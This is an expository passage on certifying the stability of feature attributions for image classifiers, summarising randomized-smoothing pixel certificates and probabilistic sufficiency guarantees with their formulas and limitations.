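A search for unstable explanations may miss the worst case. Some researchers therefore try to prove that no change below a certain size can alter an explanation. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, do this separately for each pixel of an image:

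1. Add random noise to the image and compute its attribution map.
2. Label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Repeat this for 100 noisy copies. If a statistical test shows that a pixel gets the same label more than 75% of the time, certify that label. Otherwise, leave the pixel undecided.

The certified labels then stay the same for any change to the image shorter than

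R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, τ is the required share of copies, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.10. Because the method estimates the shares from samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and not with certainty.

A change of length 0.10 across the whole image is very small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing each of the 150,528 values by 8 levels out of 255, the limit in Ghorbani and colleagues' main experiments, gives a change of length about 12. The certificate therefore doesn't rule out the attacks they found. It also applies to the averaged map of important and unimportant pixels, not to the original attributions, so it doesn't guarantee their exact sizes.

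#### Stable maps that show nothing

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers. When they computed the maps at the level of the input pixels, they could certify almost no pixels for most of the gradient-based methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which averages the network's output over random masks, did much better. These two methods also had the best overall balance of stability, faithfulness and accuracy in locating the right object.

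To test whether the explanations highlighted the right part of an image, the researchers put four images of different classes in a square and measured what fraction of the certified important pixels fell in the correct image. Random guessing would score 25%. For one of the classifiers, plain gradients computed at the network's last spatial layer were among the most stable explanations, but they did no better than chance. They formed nearly the same grid pattern whatever the image showed, so they are a real example of an almost constant explanation.

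A common test of faithfulness did not detect the problem. When the researchers deleted the pixels that these maps marked as important, the classifier's confidence fell steeply, which would normally suggest that the maps were faithful. The researchers think confidence fell because deleting pixels in a grid pattern damaged the image. A bank or hospital that checked only stability and the effect of deleting pixels could have approved these maps.

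#### Adding features to an explanation

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "stability" in a different sense. The researchers give the model only the features an explanation selects, then add a few others and check whether the prediction stays the same. In one example, a network recognized a sea turtle from the image patches LIME had selected, but switched to "coral reef" when given three more. This tests whether the selected features are enough to support the prediction, not whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

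Earlier guarantees of this kind required a smoothed model that averages its predictions over inputs with randomly hidden features. If the model keeps each feature with probability λ, the guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) added features. Keeping a quarter of the features allows a guarantee for up to two added features but considerably reduces accuracy. Jin and colleagues found that keeping at least half usually made predictions more resistant to added features, with little loss of accuracy.

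Their own method doesn't need smoothing. It adds random sets of features and counts how often the prediction survives. To estimate this rate to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it needs

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. An estimate within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 185 samples, however many features the model has. The method works for any model, but the result is an average over random additions. A prediction that survives 99% of them could still change when someone deliberately adds the wrong three patches.
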